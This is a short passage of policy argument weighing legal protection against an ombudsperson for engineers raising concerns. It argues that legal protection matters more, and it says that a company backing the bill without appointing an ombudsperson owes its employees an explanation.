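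If a campaign can pursue only one of legal protection and an ombudsperson, it should choose legal protection, because without it an ombudsperson can do little for an engineer whose company ignores the office. But the two draw on different resources, since Congress has to pass the law and a company can fund an ombudsperson itself. A company that publicly supports the bill but refuses to appoint an ombudsperson in the meantime should explain why its employees have to wait.
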